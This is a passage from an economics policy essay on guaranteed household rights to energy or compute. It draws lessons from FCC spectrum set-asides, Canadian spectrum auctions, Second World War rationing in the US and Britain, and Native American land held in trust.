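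The FCC therefore protected taxpayers from a bad deal but did very little for small businesses. The licences covered areas with more than 100 million people, including New York and Chicago, and went unused for over ten years. The delay arose partly because the FCC's authority to hold auctions had lapsed and partly because it checked eligibility only after the bidding. Local companies that had lost to Northstar or SNR in 2015 had no obvious way to recover the opportunity. A reserve of energy for households should be easier to police, since an official can confirm that a person lives at an address without studying their loan agreements.

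### When favouring weak bidders raises revenue

Ayres and Cramton (1995) argued in *The Case for Affirmative Action* that helping weak bidders can raise a government's revenue, though governments often assume it costs money. Suppose there are two identical licences, two strong companies that would each pay up to $100 million for one, and two weak companies that would each pay up to $50 million. In an open auction, the strong companies need only outbid the weak ones, so they pay just over $50 million each and the state collects about $100 million. If the state reserves one licence for the weak companies, the strong ones must bid against each other for the other licence, and its price rises to nearly $100 million. The reserved licence sells for nearly $50 million, so the state collects about $150 million.

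Ayres and Cramton found this effect in a 1994 auction of paging licences, in which businesses owned by women and minorities effectively paid only half what they bid. One company, PageMart, was about to win five licences for $76 million when a subsidised rival began to bid against it. PageMart still won them but paid $93 million. The newspaper article put the government's gain at about $15 million after subtracting the subsidies, and the academic version, *Deficit Reduction Through Diversity*, put it at $45 million.

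This result holds only when there are too few strong bidders. With a third strong company in the example, the open auction would raise nearly $200 million and the reserved licence would cost the state about $50 million. The weak bidders must also be willing to bid seriously and be independent of the strong ones. In the earlier example of the two phone companies, a 25 percent credit would let a newcomer bid up to $80 million and pay $60 million. The established company would still win, but for $80 million instead of $60 million, so the state would gain $20 million. If the established company bid through a nominee, it would get the licence for $60 million and the state would gain nothing.

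Closed blocks can be expensive even when everyone is honest. *Set-Asides and Subsidies in Auctions* (Athey, Coey and Levin, 2013) studied US government timber sales, some of which were open only to small firms. It estimated that excluding large firms from a sale reduced revenue by 5 percent and the total value created by 17 percent. Revenue would have fallen by 30 percent if more small firms had not joined the bidding. By the same estimates, a 6 percent subsidy for small firms in all the sales would have given them the same amount of timber as the set-asides did, with prices 4 percent higher.

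For energy, this suggests that reserving power for households may cost a state less than it seems. Suppose a state sells 100 units to data centres at $50 each, for $5,000. If it keeps 20 units for households and the price of the remaining 80 rises above $62.50, it collects more than before. But the price will rise that much only if data centres have few other places to buy power. If they can easily build elsewhere, the price will hardly rise and the state will lose nearly $1,000. A subsidy like the one Athey and colleagues favour would be a poor substitute for the reserve, because it wouldn't guarantee that households won any power.

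### Schools and the 2.5 GHz band

In 1963 the FCC reserved frequencies around 2.5 gigahertz (GHz) for schools and universities to broadcast lessons to classrooms. Few schools needed that much capacity. In 1983 the FCC let them lease unused capacity to commercial companies, and later rules allowed them to lease up to 95 percent of their total capacity. The frequencies turned out to be excellent for mobile internet. The carrier Clearwire collected leases across the country, Sprint bought Clearwire, and T-Mobile bought Sprint in 2020.

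By then most of the band was educational in name only. In 2019 the FCC voted three to two to abolish the requirement to use it for education, and let schools sell their licences to anyone. It also decided to auction the unassigned parts of the band rather than offer them to schools. T-Mobile won about 90 percent of the licences in the 2022 auction. Each step made some sense at the time, since schools were not using the spectrum and carriers could, but together they ended a reservation that had lasted more than half a century.

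In return the schools mainly got rent. Most leases are confidential, so it is hard to say how much, but a school with only one possible tenant had little bargaining power. Some licence holders also got internet access. Two non-profit groups, Mobile Beacon and Mobile Citizen, used their leases to offer schools, libraries and charities unlimited mobile internet for about $10 a month. Northern Michigan University kept the use of its spectrum and built its own network for students and people living nearby.

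Even the cheap internet access depended on an older Sprint network, which the company prepared to close in 2015. The two groups went to court, and a Massachusetts judge ordered Sprint to delay the closure in some cities. A right to compute could lose its value in the same way. A lifetime allowance of tokens on a particular AI model would be worth very little once the provider retired that model, so the contract would have to guarantee access to its successors.

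### Tribal licences

Before the 2022 auction, the FCC gave Native American tribes the first chance to claim unassigned 2.5 GHz spectrum over their rural land. Tribes paid nothing for these licences. They could apply from February to early September 2020. The FCC received more than 400 applications and granted over 300 licences.

These licences came with a duty to provide service. A tribe that offered mobile internet had to cover half the people in its licence area within two years and 80 percent within five, or it could lose the licence. Even if a tribe leased its spectrum to a carrier, someone still had to serve the people living on its land. The schools' licences did not tie the income from spectrum to its use in this way, so a school could collect rent while its pupils had no internet at home.

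The scheme also covered only frequencies that nobody already held, so a tribe whose land lay inside the area of a school's existing licence might get very little. The application period fell during the first months of the pandemic, when many tribal offices were closed, and the FCC extended it by only 30 days. When people must apply for a right, some of those who need it most will miss out. Automatic enrolment would avoid this for household energy.

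### Canada's new entrants

Canada set aside spectrum to bring new companies into a market dominated by three carriers, Rogers, Bell and Telus. In its 2008 auction it reserved 40 of 105 MHz for other bidders and barred the winners from selling the reserved licences to those carriers for five years. Cramton and colleagues report that every area of the country got at least one new entrant.

Some of the winners never became competitors. The cable company Shaw paid about C$190 million for licences but gave up its plan for a mobile network. In 2013 it sold Rogers an option to buy the licences, and Rogers bought them in 2015, after the ban had expired, for C$350 million. Shaw earned a return of roughly 9 percent a year on spectrum it had never used. Videotron, a Quebec cable company, built a network in its home province but sold its Toronto licence to Rogers in 2017 for C$184 million, about twice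 what it had paid.

Other newcomers struggled. In 2013 the government blocked Telus from buying one of them, Mobilicity, because the five years were not yet over. Rogers bought it in 2015, and in the same round of deals passed some spectrum to another newcomer, Wind. Wind, since renamed Freedom, now belongs to Videotron. When the government approved that purchase in 2023, it made Videotron promise not to sell Freedom's licences for ten years and to offer prices about 20 percent lower than its rivals'.

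The set-aside probably did help customers where the newcomers stayed. Canada's Competition Bureau found in 2019 that the three big carriers charged 35 to 40 percent less in places where smaller rivals had more than 5.5 percent of the market. The set-aside can't explain the whole difference, because the smaller rivals include SaskTel, a publicly owned phone company in Saskatchewan that is much older than the auction, and regions differ in other ways too. But a gap of that size affects every customer in a region, including those who never buy from the newcomer.

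### Leases, holding periods and energy rights

Shaw's shareholders and many schools received income from reserved spectrum that large carriers used. This need not be a failure if the aim is to provide income, because a right that holders can freely resell works much like a rent dividend. But Canada wanted competition and Congress wanted small businesses to provide phone service, and a holder who only collects rent achieves neither.

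A holding period delays sales without changing the holder's wish to sell. Shaw arranged its sale to Rogers before the ban expired. The two DISH companies were to sell themselves after five years, and under US rules at the time, a small business that sold its licence after five years no longer had to repay any of its discount. If data centres still want power in ten years, a ten-year ban on selling household energy rights would only delay the sales. A ban on selling the right itself, rather than a month's power, would need to be permanent.

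Such a ban would have to cover long leases too. A family that leases its 300 kWh a month for thirty years in return for a lump sum has in effect sold the right, and children born into that household would grow up without it. Limiting leases to one month, or perhaps one year, would prevent this and let people change their minds when prices rose.

Companies might also recruit nominees, as they have done with land that only certain people may own. A data centre could pay 100,000 households $10 a month each and use their 30 million kWh. If that power were worth $60 per household, the company would keep $5 million a month. The FCC took years to work out who controlled two companies, and no regulator could apply its six questions to 100,000 families. It would be simpler for the state to run the only market in which households may sell their unused power, and to pay every seller the full market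 price. A data centre would then gain nothing by recruiting families, because their power would cost it as much as anyone else's.

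## Wartime rationing: equal shares, coupons and controlled prices

During the Second World War, the American and British governments gave whole populations rights to physical quantities of goods, and ran the system with paper coupons, shopkeepers and volunteers. A ration is a fixed amount of a good per person, and the holder usually hands over a coupon and pays a controlled price to get it. In wartime it was a maximum as well as an entitlement. The US government told the public in *Rationing, Why and How* that a millionaire could buy no more sugar than someone who could just afford one ration.

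### How a coupon travelled

The Office of Price Administration (OPA) ran American rationing and set legal maximum prices. To buy sugar, a shopper gave the grocer money and a coupon. The grocer needed that coupon to buy more sugar from the wholesaler, the wholesaler needed it to buy from the refinery, and the refinery surrendered it to the OPA. Officials called this "flowback", according to the OPA's short history, *Rationing in World War II* (1946).

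Suppose a grocer starts with 500 pounds of sugar and sells 50 pounds a week without coupons. The grocer can replace only the sugar sold for coupons, so the stock shrinks by 50 pounds a week and runs out after ten weeks. To keep selling illegally, the grocer needs forged or stolen coupons, or a supplier who is also cheating.

In Britain, shoppers registered with a particular shop. The Ministry of Food then supplied the shop with enough for its registered customers, as Spartacus Educational's *Black Market* describes. This made it easier to work out how much each shop needed, but families could not go elsewhere if they disliked their grocer.

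Ration coupons soon overwhelmed American shops. In 1943 shops were handling 14 billion points and 3.5 billion coupons a month, according to Time magazine. In Philadelphia, wholesalers' salesmen dumped loose coupons into bushel baskets and took them to a bank, which sent them back to the OPA. To fix this, the OPA copied ration banking from England. A grocer deposited coupons in a bank account and paid the wholesaler with a cheque written in pounds of sugar or in points. The OPA paid the banks about $12 million a year, Time reported, or about 9 cents per American, though most banks still lost money on the work.

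### Why coupons needed price and supply controls

The Office of Price Administration's *OPA Is Our Battle Line* (1943), a handbook for its staff, explains why rationing and price control had to be used together. With a price ceiling but no rationing, the people with the most time to shop would empty the shelves, and everyone else would be tempted to pay more than the legal price. With rationing but no ceiling, the only shop in town could charge coupon holders as much as they were able to pay, and a poor family could have a coupon for sugar but be unable to afford it.

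A coupon is also worthless if the shop has no sugar, so other government agencies decided how much of each good civilians could have, and the OPA issued coupons to match. The armed forces and America's allies had priority. In 1943 the agency in charge of oil ranked civilian supply seventh on its list of important jobs, according to a report quoted in Automobile and American Life's *The Black Market* (2015).

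Wartime rationing divided fairly what was left after priority uses had been met. An energy ration on the same model would serve data centres first and divide the remainder equally among households, which could leave each with very little. To guarantee a household ration, the system would have to serve households first, as South Africa's Reserve does with water.

### Equal shares, points and need

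The OPA used four methods for individual consumers:

- Uniform coupons gave everyone the same amount of one good, such as sugar or shoes.
- Points gave everyone the same budget to spend across a group of goods, such as meat, fats and cheese.
- Differential coupons gave people different amounts of petrol or heating oil according to need.
- Certificates let a person buy a single item, such as a tyre or a stove, after proving a need for it.

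Equal shares work only if each share is big enough to use. When bicycle rationing began in July 1942, the OPA had 240,000 bicycles, or about one for every 540 Americans, so it reserved them for people who could not get to work otherwise. A compute ration could have the same problem if each person's share were too small to complete a useful task.

Points let people choose among rationed foods. In 1943 each American received 64 red points a month for meat, fish and dairy products, according to the National Women's History Museum's *Food Rationing and Canning in World War II*. A pound of bacon cost about 30 cents and required seven points, according to the National WWII Museum. Someone who bought four pounds of bacon paid about $1.20 and used 28 points. The remaining 36 points would be enough for nine pounds of a cut that required four points a pound.

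The OPA could also steer demand by changing the number of points each food required. If bacon ran short and the OPA raised it to nine points a pound, the same four pounds would take 36 points, leaving enough for only seven pounds of the other cut. Some people would switch away from bacon, even though its price in money had not changed. An electricity ration could work similarly, with a kilowatt-hour requiring three points on a winter evening and one at midday.

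Points allow for differences in taste, but not for differences in how much people need overall. A household with electric heating needs more points than a neighbour without it, whatever the exchange rate between evening and midday power. Equal rations have this weakness in Weitzman's model, and both governments had to deal with it.

The US rationed petrol by class of driver. The National Park Service's *Rationing of Non-Food Items on the World War II Home Front* describes the stickers that drivers had to display on their windscreens. Most had an A sticker, worth 2 to 4 gallons a week. A B sticker, worth 8 to 10 gallons, went to people who drove a long way to work and carried passengers. Doctors, mail carriers and others with critical jobs had C stickers and could get much more. An X sticker carried no limit, and some members of Congress caused a controversy by obtaining one.

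Adams and de Zwarte explain in *Rationing in Britain during World War II* that Britain adjusted some rations for age, illness and type of work. For instance, pregnant and nursing mothers could get more milk. The government also provided food outside the ration. Workplace canteens and state-run restaurants served meals without coupons, and the number of school meals rose from about 160,000 before the war to 1.6 million in 1945.

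Bread stayed off the ration throughout the war, so people with large appetites could fill up on it without proving a need. Electricity has no unrationed substitute, so a household that had used up its allowance would need a way to top up, or an official would have to judge its claim for more. American local boards had the discretion to raise individual rations, which led to accusations of corruption and favouritism, according to EBSCO, a reference publisher.

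### Forgery, overcharging and favours

In 1943 the journalist Mike Miller drove from the Mexican border to the Canadian one with only an A sticker on the windscreen. Some filling stations refused to serve him, but many sold him petrol without coupons at the ordinary price, and nobody asked to see a ration book. *Automobile and American Life*, which retells the story, says some of the spare petrol came from truck drivers who reported using fuel that was still in their tanks and received more coupons.

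Forgers and thieves supplied coupons too. *Black Markets during World War II*, a chapter by a student, cites an OPA estimate that 5 percent of petrol sales involved counterfeit stamps. It also cites another estimate that people bought 8 percent of fuel illegally. The coupons were so valuable that local boards kept their reserves in vaults, according to the National Archives' *The Coupon Craze of the 1940s* (2011).

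Tyre prices on the black market could rise far above the legal maximum. Time's *Bootlegging is Back* reported that a tyre that had once sold for about $12 was fetching $30 to $60, and that one film actress in Los Angeles paid $800 for eight.

Sellers could also lower the quality. British butchers sold black-market horsemeat at a premium to customers who wanted a chop until rationing ended in 1954, according to Roodhouse (2013). If the state paid an AI company a fixed price per token, the company could likewise save money by giving ration holders a weaker model, and many of them might not notice.

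False claims were easy to make and hard to disprove. British officials suspected that 90 percent of people who claimed to have lost their ration books were lying, but they usually issued a new book anyway. The true share may have been much lower. The figure comes from Singleton's (2000) review of the historian Ina Zweiniger-Bargielowska's book *Austerity in Britain*.

Favouritism was harder still to police. Shopkeepers kept scarce goods, such as cigarettes, under the counter for regular customers, who might pay only the normal price. A sale at that price left no forged coupon or illegal price for an inspector to find.

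### How far to trust the black-market estimates

In 1944 the New York Times estimated that Americans spent $1.2 billion a year on black-market food and that 70 percent of New Yorkers had used the black market, according to EBSCO's *Black market in the 1940s*. That spending was less than 1 percent of national income, which is consistent with such widespread use if most people bought illegally only occasionally and in small amounts.

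The sociologist Marshall Clinard, who had worked in the OPA's enforcement department, published the best-known contemporary study of the black market in 1952. He concentrated on businesses and argued that established firms, not gangsters, were responsible for most of it. Some openly charged more than the legal price, while others hid the overcharge, for instance by selling short weight or a lower grade. Singleton, by contrast, says organised crime dominated the American black market. Both could be partly right, since a gang might print petrol coupons that ordinary filling stations then accepted.

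Enforcement records support Clinard's view that lawbreaking was common among businesses. The OPA imposed 259,966 sanctions and charged about one business in fifteen, according to *The Two-Price System* (2009), an article from FEE, a free-market think tank that opposes such controls. But these figures also depend on how many investigators the agency had and which offences they looked for. Honest firms could break complicated price rules by mistake, and many deliberate offenders were never caught. The economic historian Hugh Rockoff, cited in the article, warns that any estimate of the black market has a wide margin of error.

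Rockoff's comparisons are more reliable than any single percentage. Mills and Rockoff (1987) concluded in *Compliance with Price Controls in the United States and the United Kingdom* that Britain had less evasion. They thought this was mainly because Britain controlled every stage of production, allowed fewer varieties of each product and spent relatively more on enforcement. In an earlier paper, *The Response of the Giant Corporations to Wage and Price Controls*, Rockoff found that the largest American companies complied well, but only because the government also controlled what materials they could get.

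The two historians of Britain differ mostly in emphasis. Zweiniger-Bargielowska describes a thriving black market that undermined equal shares without destroying them, and shows how farmers withheld food from official channels. Roodhouse finds that lawbreaking was widespread but much less common than it could have been, given how few resources the police had and how great the temptations were. Roodhouse calls the black market "socially significant but economically unimportant". Naylor (2015), in *Black Market Britain*, suspects that Roodhouse is right, but objects that he never settles how to distinguish the black market from favours between neighbours. If that boundary were drawn differently, the same evidence could support the opposite conclusion.

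We can be fairly confident that Britain had less evasion than the US, and that most British evasion was petty. Nobody knows what percentage of rationed goods was diverted from the rationing system in either country.

### Enforcement and consent

By June 1945 the OPA had about 27,000 paid rationing staff, or one for every 4,800 Americans. More than 100,000 volunteers ran the 5,600 local boards, and volunteer price panels checked shops' prices. The OPA printed coupons on special paper with ink that glowed under violet light. But filling station attendants had no violet lamps, and officials often discovered a forgery only after the petrol had been sold and the coupon had reached a bank. From March 1944 the OPA put serial numbers on the more generous B and C coupons so that it could trace them.

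Its most useful penalty was to shut offenders out of the system. *Automobile and American Life* reports that more than 4,000 filling stations lost their licence to sell petrol and 32,500 drivers lost their coupons. A government could shut out a dishonest electricity supplier or AI company in the same way, but it could hardly cut off a family's heating because someone had sold part of their ration.

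British enforcement was vigorous too. The Ministry of Food had brought 39,927 prosecutions by the end of 1941, or about 1,400 a month, according to Hansard (1942), the record of debates in Parliament. This total includes lesser offences as well as black-market cases, which the minister said it was not feasible to separate out.

Roodhouse emphasises consent more than Mills and Rockoff do. According to *Black Market Britain 1939-55*, the London Review of Books' review of Roodhouse's book, people obeyed the rules they thought fair and ignored some of the others. Many saw no sense in having to return spare coupons rather than swap them. Sah's comparison suggests they had a point, because a poor family would usually gain from selling what it did not need. The authorities tended to overlook small offences but made examples of famous people. The public generally approved when the composer Ivor Novello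 went to prison for misusing petrol.

These explanations are compatible. Tight control of suppliers limited how much could be sold illegally, and people were less willing to buy illegally because they believed the rich were also obeying the rules. That belief was not entirely justified, since expensive restaurants served meals without coupons, which caused much resentment. In a survey of 2,047 people in June 1942, more than half approved of food rationing and only 14 percent were dissatisfied. Manual workers in heavy industry were the least satisfied, largely because they thought the rations were too small for hard physical work.

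### Food, health and sugar

British rationing made diets more equal. Early in the war, working-class people consumed as little as 87 percent of the calories and 83 percent of the protein that middle-class people did, according to figures from Zweiniger-Bargielowska that Adams and de Zwarte reproduce. The gap then narrowed, partly because middle-class diets got worse, and the poorest workers gained the most.

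Singleton reports that the poor ate better during the war than in the 1930s and that health improved significantly, especially among children in poor urban areas. Rationing was not the only cause, because the war also brought nearly full employment and the government expanded school meals at the same time.

The end of sugar rationing provides much better evidence, though only about one food. Britain stopped rationing sugar in September 1953, and average consumption soon nearly doubled, from about 40 to 80 grams a day. Gracner, Boone and Gertler (2024) studied about 60,000 people born between October 1951 and March 1956, comparing how many of those born before and after the change had developed diabetes or high blood pressure more than fifty years later. Parents could not have planned a birth around the date, so children born a little earlier or later should have been similar in most other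 ways.

People who lived under sugar rationing from conception to about age two had a roughly 35 percent lower risk of type 2 diabetes and a 20 percent lower risk of high blood pressure. Among those who did develop these diseases, diabetes began about four years later and high blood pressure about two years later. Rationing during pregnancy alone accounted for about a third of the reduction in risk.

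*Exposure to sugar rationing in first 1000 days after conception* used a similar design to study heart disease and strokes in 63,433 people. People exposed to rationing in the womb and for one to two years afterwards were about 20 percent less likely to develop cardiovascular disease at any given age than people who were never exposed (hazard ratio 0.80; plausible range for the reduction, 10 to 27 percent).

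Both studies use the same group of volunteers, UK Biobank, so the second is not a fully independent check on the first. Other foods also came off the ration in 1953 and 1954. But sugar consumption changed especially sharply, and people exposed to rationing for longer had lower risk, so sugar probably caused much of the difference.

These health benefits came from limiting sugar, not from guaranteeing a minimum, so we can't infer from them whether a guaranteed block of electricity would improve anyone's health, especially if people could buy more. The narrower class gap in diets is more relevant, although it also depended on limiting what richer people could buy.

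### Why support fell after 1945

The US ended most rationing within months of victory, though sugar was still rationed in November 1946. It kept many price ceilings, and Time magazine soon described queues for nylon stockings, "no-butter-today" signs and a growing black market. Without coupons, scarce goods went to whoever heard about them first or knew the shopkeeper, as the OPA had predicted in its handbook.

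Britain, by contrast, extended rationing after the war. The Labour government began rationing bread in July 1946, although it had not been rationed during the war, and some rationing continued until 1954. Ministers blamed a world food crisis, the need to feed Germany and a shortage of foreign currency. At first most people accepted this, but by 1947 some were complaining of "patriotic fatigue". Women bore most of the burden, because they did the queuing and cooking and often gave up part of their own food for their families.

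The shortage had also become more clearly a matter of political choice. Singleton points out that the government spent scarce dollars on keeping troops overseas and on American tobacco, which it did not ration. The Conservatives campaigned against controls. They gained 989 seats in local elections after 1945, according to *Wartime Rationing During World War II and the Effect of Public Opinion*, an article in a student journal, though rationing was not the only issue. Zweiniger-Bargielowska concludes that housewives' anger contributed materially to Labour's defeat in 1951.

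It is less clear how much people's values changed. Naylor thinks Roodhouse is probably right that commitment weakened after the war, but that the account rests more on supposition than fact. Working-class people seem to have turned against rationing later than the middle class, which makes sense, because the middle class had given up more under equal shares.

### What would carry over to a permanent scheme

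A permanent energy ration would lack the shared emergency of wartime. It would be more like British rationing in 1950 than in 1942, with no clear end date and with opponents who could promise to abolish it. It would probably last longer if it guaranteed a minimum and let people buy more, because richer households would give up less. Wartime governments could not easily allow extra purchases, since they were trying to reduce total consumption to free supplies for the war.

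Electricity meets the other conditions well. Each area usually has one network, and meters can replace the coupons and the grocers who handled them. A kilowatt-hour at a given time and place is also a completely standard good. Compute comes from fairly few large providers, but people can also use foreign services or run models on their own machines. Compute is also much less standard than electricity, so a ration would need to specify a minimum quality as well as a number of tokens.

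Wartime governments also knew whom they were supplying. Britain had printed 50 million ration books by the summer of 1939, and the US gave one to every civilian, including babies. Utilities know who holds each account but not how many people live at the address. AI providers know even less, since one person can open several accounts. Guaranteeing either energy or compute to each person would need a register of people, and officials would have to decide what to do when someone loses the means to claim their share, as with a lost ration book.

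The difference between the ration price and the market price would still tempt people to cheat. At the earlier prices of 20 and 70 cents per kWh, a 300 kWh ration is worth $150 a month more to a data centre than the household pays for it. A family can't easily run a cable to a data centre, but it could run AI chips in its garage and sell the computing power. A state-run market for unused power, which is also useful against nominee holders, would remove most of this temptation.

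Finally, a permanent scheme should not control every price. Even at its peak, American rationing covered only slightly more than 20 percent of the consumer price index, according to Rockoff's *Drastic Measures* (1984). Wartime governments could hold prices down because they also told factories what to make. In peacetime, a low price for all electricity would discourage companies from building the power stations needed to end the shortage. Controlling the price of only the first 300 kWh per household, and selling the rest at the market price, would preserve much more of that incentive, provided the state paid suppliers properly for the guaranteed electricity.

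## Reserved land that its holders may not sell

Many small companies sold their reserved spectrum to the large carriers once they were allowed to, and households might do the same with energy rights. A permanent ban on sales would prevent this, but it would also stop people from making some choices that would benefit them. Governments have banned sales of indigenous peoples' land for well over a century, so there is evidence of both effects. The best evidence comes from the United States, where some plots are still under a ban that dates from 1887, while neighboring plots have been free of it for generations.

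### The Dawes Act

Some Native nations restricted land sales themselves. Individuals and villages could use land and trade their rights to it with fellow members, but not with outsiders, according to ICT's *How US allotment policy devastated Native lands*. In the 1830s the Creek and Cherokee passed laws against selling land without the national council's permission, and they executed some prominent leaders for breaking them.

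The General Allotment Act of 1887, known as the Dawes Act, broke up common ownership of reservations. Federal agents divided the land into plots called allotments, usually 160 acres for the head of a household and 80 for a single adult. *Property Rights without Transfer Rights* (Dippel, Frye and Leonard, 2020) describes the law's backers as an unlikely alliance of reformers, who wanted to turn Native Americans into farmers, and western politicians and land speculators, who wanted the leftover land for white settlers.

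The reformers feared that settlers would cheat the new owners, so they had the government hold the legal title in trust for 25 years. During that time the owner could live on the plot, farm it and keep the income, but could not sell it. After that the owner would receive full title (fee simple) and could sell or mortgage the land.

In 1906 the Burke Act let the government grant full title early to anyone it judged "competent", and full title made the land taxable, according to Project 1492. Congress ended allotment in 1934 and indefinitely extended the trust on plots still in it. By then the government had allotted 118 of 213 reservations, according to the encyclopedia article *Dawes General Allotment Act*.

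Native land shrank from 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934, according to the US Federal Emergency Management Agency's page *Allotment and Attempted Assimilation Period (1871-1928)*. The encyclopedia article puts the remainder at 52 million, which is consistent with the loss of more than 86 million acres given in the National Library of Medicine's *U.S. subdivides reservation land; sells off surplus*. Both estimates mean that Native Americans lost more than 60 percent of their land in 47 years.

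### How the land was lost

Most of the loss came from the government's own sales, not from Native owners selling their plots. After giving each family an allotment, the government declared the rest of the reservation surplus and opened it to settlers. If 500 families on a 200,000-acre reservation received 160 acres each, they kept 80,000 acres and lost 120,000. About 60 million acres were lost this way, or two thirds of the total loss. A ban on sales by families could not prevent these sales, because the government made them. In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the US Supreme Court held that Congress could open a reservation without the tribe's consent, even if a treaty required it.

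Owners lost most of the other 30 million acres after the ban no longer applied. Officials gave many owners full title they had not asked for. The county then taxed the land and sold it if the owner could not pay. Other owners sold because they were in debt or had no money to farm. Federal spending on farm equipment was often no more than $10 a person each year, according to *Indian General Allotment Act (Dawes Act) (1887)*. A 1902 law also let heirs sell a dead owner's allotment before the 25 years were over.

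Outsiders could lease land that they could not buy. According to the same article, the government often forced owners to lease plots it thought they were not using productively, usually for little money. On the Fort Hall reservation in Idaho, non-Native farmers at one time held about 93 percent of the land under farm leases, including most of the irrigated part. Like the schools that leased out their spectrum, these owners kept the title while others used the resource.

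### The Osage and their guardians

The Osage of Oklahoma avoided the surplus sales. In 1906 they divided almost all of their reservation among 2,229 members and kept the oil beneath it in common. Each member received a headright, an equal share of the oil income. This rent dividend was very large, about $13,000 per headright in 1925.

Osage holders could not sell their headrights, but outsiders could inherit them. Some white men married into Osage families and had their Osage relatives murdered to collect the headrights. At least two dozen Osage people were murdered in the early 1920s, and the true number is probably higher. In 1925 Congress barred non-Osage people from inheriting headrights from anyone with at least half Osage ancestry.

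Guardians also stole much of the Osage's income without resorting to murder. From 1921 many Osage adults could draw no more than $1,000 a quarter of their own money unless an official had certified them as competent. County courts appointed local white lawyers and businessmen as guardians to manage the rest. These guardians charged high fees, sold their wards overpriced goods from their own shops, and sometimes took the money outright. One government estimate put these direct thefts at $8 million or more by 1925.

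A ban on sales therefore does little to protect holders if someone else collects the income on their behalf or gains from their death. A household's energy right would be safer if it went straight to each person's meter or account and ended when that person died.

### Plots with hundreds of owners

Letting the right end at death would also avoid the repeated division of ownership among heirs, which is the main reason trust land has been hard to use. When a landowner dies without a will, all the heirs usually inherit equal shares in the whole property. Ordinarily they can sell it and split the money, or one heir can take out a mortgage to buy out the others. Heirs to trust land could do neither. If each owner leaves three heirs, a plot has 3 owners after one generation, 9 after two and 81 after four.

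The government did not let Native landowners write wills until the 1910s, and few wrote them in the years that followed. The average trust plot now has 13 owners, according to Dippel and colleagues. In an extreme case they cite from 1987, a 40-acre tract had 439 owners, a third of whom received less than 5 cents a year in rent.

Shared ownership makes agreement harder. Parker and Leonard, in *Private Versus Government Ownership of Natural Resources*, studied the oil boom of 2005 to 2015 on the Fort Berthold reservation in North Dakota. Privately owned land generally produced more oil than government land, but this advantage disappeared on plots smaller than 5 acres if they had one owner, and on plots smaller than 63 acres if they had several.

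Congress tried to fix the problem in 1983 with a law that transferred the smallest shares to the tribe when their owners died. In *Hodel v. Irving* (1987), the Supreme Court struck this down because the government was taking property without paying for it, and the Constitution protected even shares worth a few cents a year.

### What the Cobell case revealed

The government collected the rent on trust land and the income from oil, timber and grazing, and was supposed to pay it to the owners. In 1996 Elouise Cobell, a banker from the Blackfeet Nation in Montana, sued on behalf of about 300,000 account holders. They asked the government to show how much it had received and where the money had gone.

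The courts found that the government did not know exactly how many accounts it managed or how much should be in them. Many records were missing, and during the case the Treasury destroyed 162 boxes of documents that might have been relevant. In 2008 a judge put the sum owed at $456 million, while the plaintiffs claimed $47 billion. Without proper accounts, nobody could show which figure was closer.

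The two sides settled in 2009 for $3.4 billion. About $1.5 billion was for the account holders, and $1.9 billion was for buying small shares in trust plots from willing sellers and returning them to the tribes. By the time the programme ended in 2022, it had bought shares equivalent to nearly 3 million acres.

### What the ban cost and what it saved

Dippel and colleagues used satellite images from 1974 to 2012 to estimate how the ban affected land use. They compared about 42,000 plots still in trust with about 26,000 that officials had converted to full title before 1934. In 1974 crops covered 27 percent of the full-title land and 10 percent of the trust land. But officials had converted more of the good farmland, so this gap is weak evidence of the ban's effect.

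The researchers therefore compared plots only with others in the same two-mile square, where the soil and terrain were similar. That reduced the 1974 gap in crops from 17 percentage points to 3.6. In the latest version of the paper, Dippel and colleagues find that full-title plots are 13 percent more likely to be developed, for instance with houses or businesses, and have 35 percent more land under crops.

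Officials might also have released the plots of the best farmers, whose families then kept farming well. To check this, the researchers used the year each person received an allotment, which depended largely on when that person was born. Each year of delay made a plot 1.8 percentage points less likely to get full title before 1934. This method gave an effect about twice as large as the comparison of neighbours did. Both methods suggest that the ban reduced land use, but the size of the reduction is uncertain.

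The paper finds evidence for three causes:

- Banks rarely lend against land that they cannot seize and sell. When more banks opened near a reservation, building increased mainly on full-title plots.
- Owners of trust land find it harder to combine plots. Full-title plots were 4.8 percentage points more likely to be part of a farm that stretched across several plots.
- Trust plots whose first owners died early, and which therefore probably have more owners today, had fewer crops than other trust plots.

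However, satellite images do not show who owns the land. Many full-title plots passed to non-Native buyers long ago, so some of the extra crops and buildings belong to those buyers' successors. The study measures the ban's effect on land use, not its effect on Native families.

*Land quality, land rights, and indigenous poverty* (Leonard, Parker and Anderson, 2020) finds that US counties with more good farmland have higher incomes, but that on reservations from 1970 to 2010, Native incomes were lowest where the share of good farmland was middling. An earlier version, *Poverty from Incomplete Property Rights*, explains why. The government left much of the worst land under tribal control and released much of the best to full ownership. It allotted the middling land too, but much of that stayed in trust and passed to ever more heirs. Once the researchers accounted for this split ownership, better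 land went with higher incomes, as it does elsewhere.

The ban on sales seems to have done less harm on its own than in combination with split inheritance and federal control. Tribes can't freely sell their common land either, yet Dippel and colleagues find that it is used slightly more than individual trust land, though the difference could be due to chance. In contrast, Anderson (2016), in testimony to a government commission, cites older estimates that the value of farming per acre was 85 to 90 percent lower on tribal trust land than on full-title land, and 30 to 40 percent lower on individual trust land. Those estimates did not compare immediately neighbouring plots, so poorer land may explain part of the gap.

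The argument for the ban is that it has helped keep land in Native hands. The government now holds about 56 million acres in trust, according to the UCLA Anderson Review, more than all the Native land that remained in 1934. The ban is not the only reason, since Congress also stopped the surplus sales and tribes have bought land back. But most of the allotments that lost the ban's protection before 1934 soon passed to outsiders.

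The UCLA article also claims that owners have lost hundreds of billions of dollars because they lack full title. This is probably far too high, because the article multiplies an early estimate of $4,000 to $15,000 an acre by all 56 million acres of trust land, most of which belongs to tribes. Dippel and colleagues later reduced the estimate to between $973 and $4,765 an acre. At those values, the loss on the roughly 10 million acres that individuals own would be about $10 billion to $48 billion. The net loss would be smaller, because owners would first have to pay for the buildings and farm improvements.

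The researchers do not conclude that every plot should go on the open market. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Property rights, land use and economic development* (2023) reports that Frye suggests lenders that specialise in Native communities. Another option is to follow Mexico's land reform of the 1990s, which let villages decide whether farmers could sell only to fellow members or to anyone. The law review article *Transforming Property* is more sceptical of the revived enthusiasm for private, freely saleable land.

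A ban on permanently selling an energy right should harm holders much less than a ban on selling land. A household can use 300 kWh a month without a mortgage, its neighbours' agreement or a 20-year investment. The ban would prevent households from borrowing against the right, an option that matters to some families, but such borrowing would also let lenders take the right.

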